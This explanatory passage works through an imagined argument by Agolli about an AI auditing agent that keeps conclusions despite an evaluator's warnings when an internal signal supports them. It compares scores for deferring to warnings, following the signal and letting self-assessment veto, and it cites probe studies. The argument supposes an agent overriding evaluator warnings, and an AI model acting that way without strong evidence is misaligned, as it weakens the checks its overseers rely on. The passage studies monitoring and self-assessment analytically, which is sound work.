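The argument uses 1,000 imaginary conclusions. An evaluator has warned about every one, and its warnings are right nine times in ten, so the reasoning is faulty in 900 cases and sound in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping a faulty one loses 1 point, and withdrawing a conclusion earns 0. The internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the faulty ones.

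| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Faulty conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to every warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |

Following the signal is best here only because the signal is very good. With nine faulty conclusions for every sound one, the signal must be more than nine times as common in sound cases as in faulty ones to beat deferring, and here it is 19 times as common. A signal present in 80% of sound cases and 10% of faulty ones would score 80 − 90 = −10, which is worse than deferring, even though its AUROC would be 0.85, the same as the probe's on Mistral's trivia answers. A graded signal with that AUROC might still succeed with a stricter cut-off, but the requirement is demanding when most warnings are right.

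Agolli then gives the self-assessment some evidence of its own, which makes it right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The self-assessment approves 39 of the 140 conclusions kept because of the signal and rejects the other 101, but 57 of those it rejects are sound. Despite its overall accuracy, it is therefore wrong in most of the cases where its veto would change the outcome, and enforcing the veto would lower the score from 50 to 37.

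Negative self-assessments are still useful. Among the conclusions kept because of the signal, 44 of the 101 with a negative self-assessment are faulty, compared with one of the 39 with a positive one. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative self-assessment should prompt a check before the agent reports or acts on a conclusion, but should not automatically force the agent to withdraw it. Designers should make withdrawal automatic only if they have evidence that this improves results in the disputed cases.

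An auditing agent might also make the opposite mistake and keep a conclusion that its self-assessment has correctly rejected. Letting the self-assessment veto the conclusion would then fix the mistake. The two conflicts look the same from outside, so training an agent simply to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree could damage whichever was right.

Agolli states that no current system has been shown to fit the imaginary agent. The existing studies measure whether answers are correct, but the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. The studies also do not show that such a signal guides a model's decisions after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. For one signal there is evidence of the opposite, because Gemma 3 27B's self-assessment draws on the evaluation stored just after its answer.
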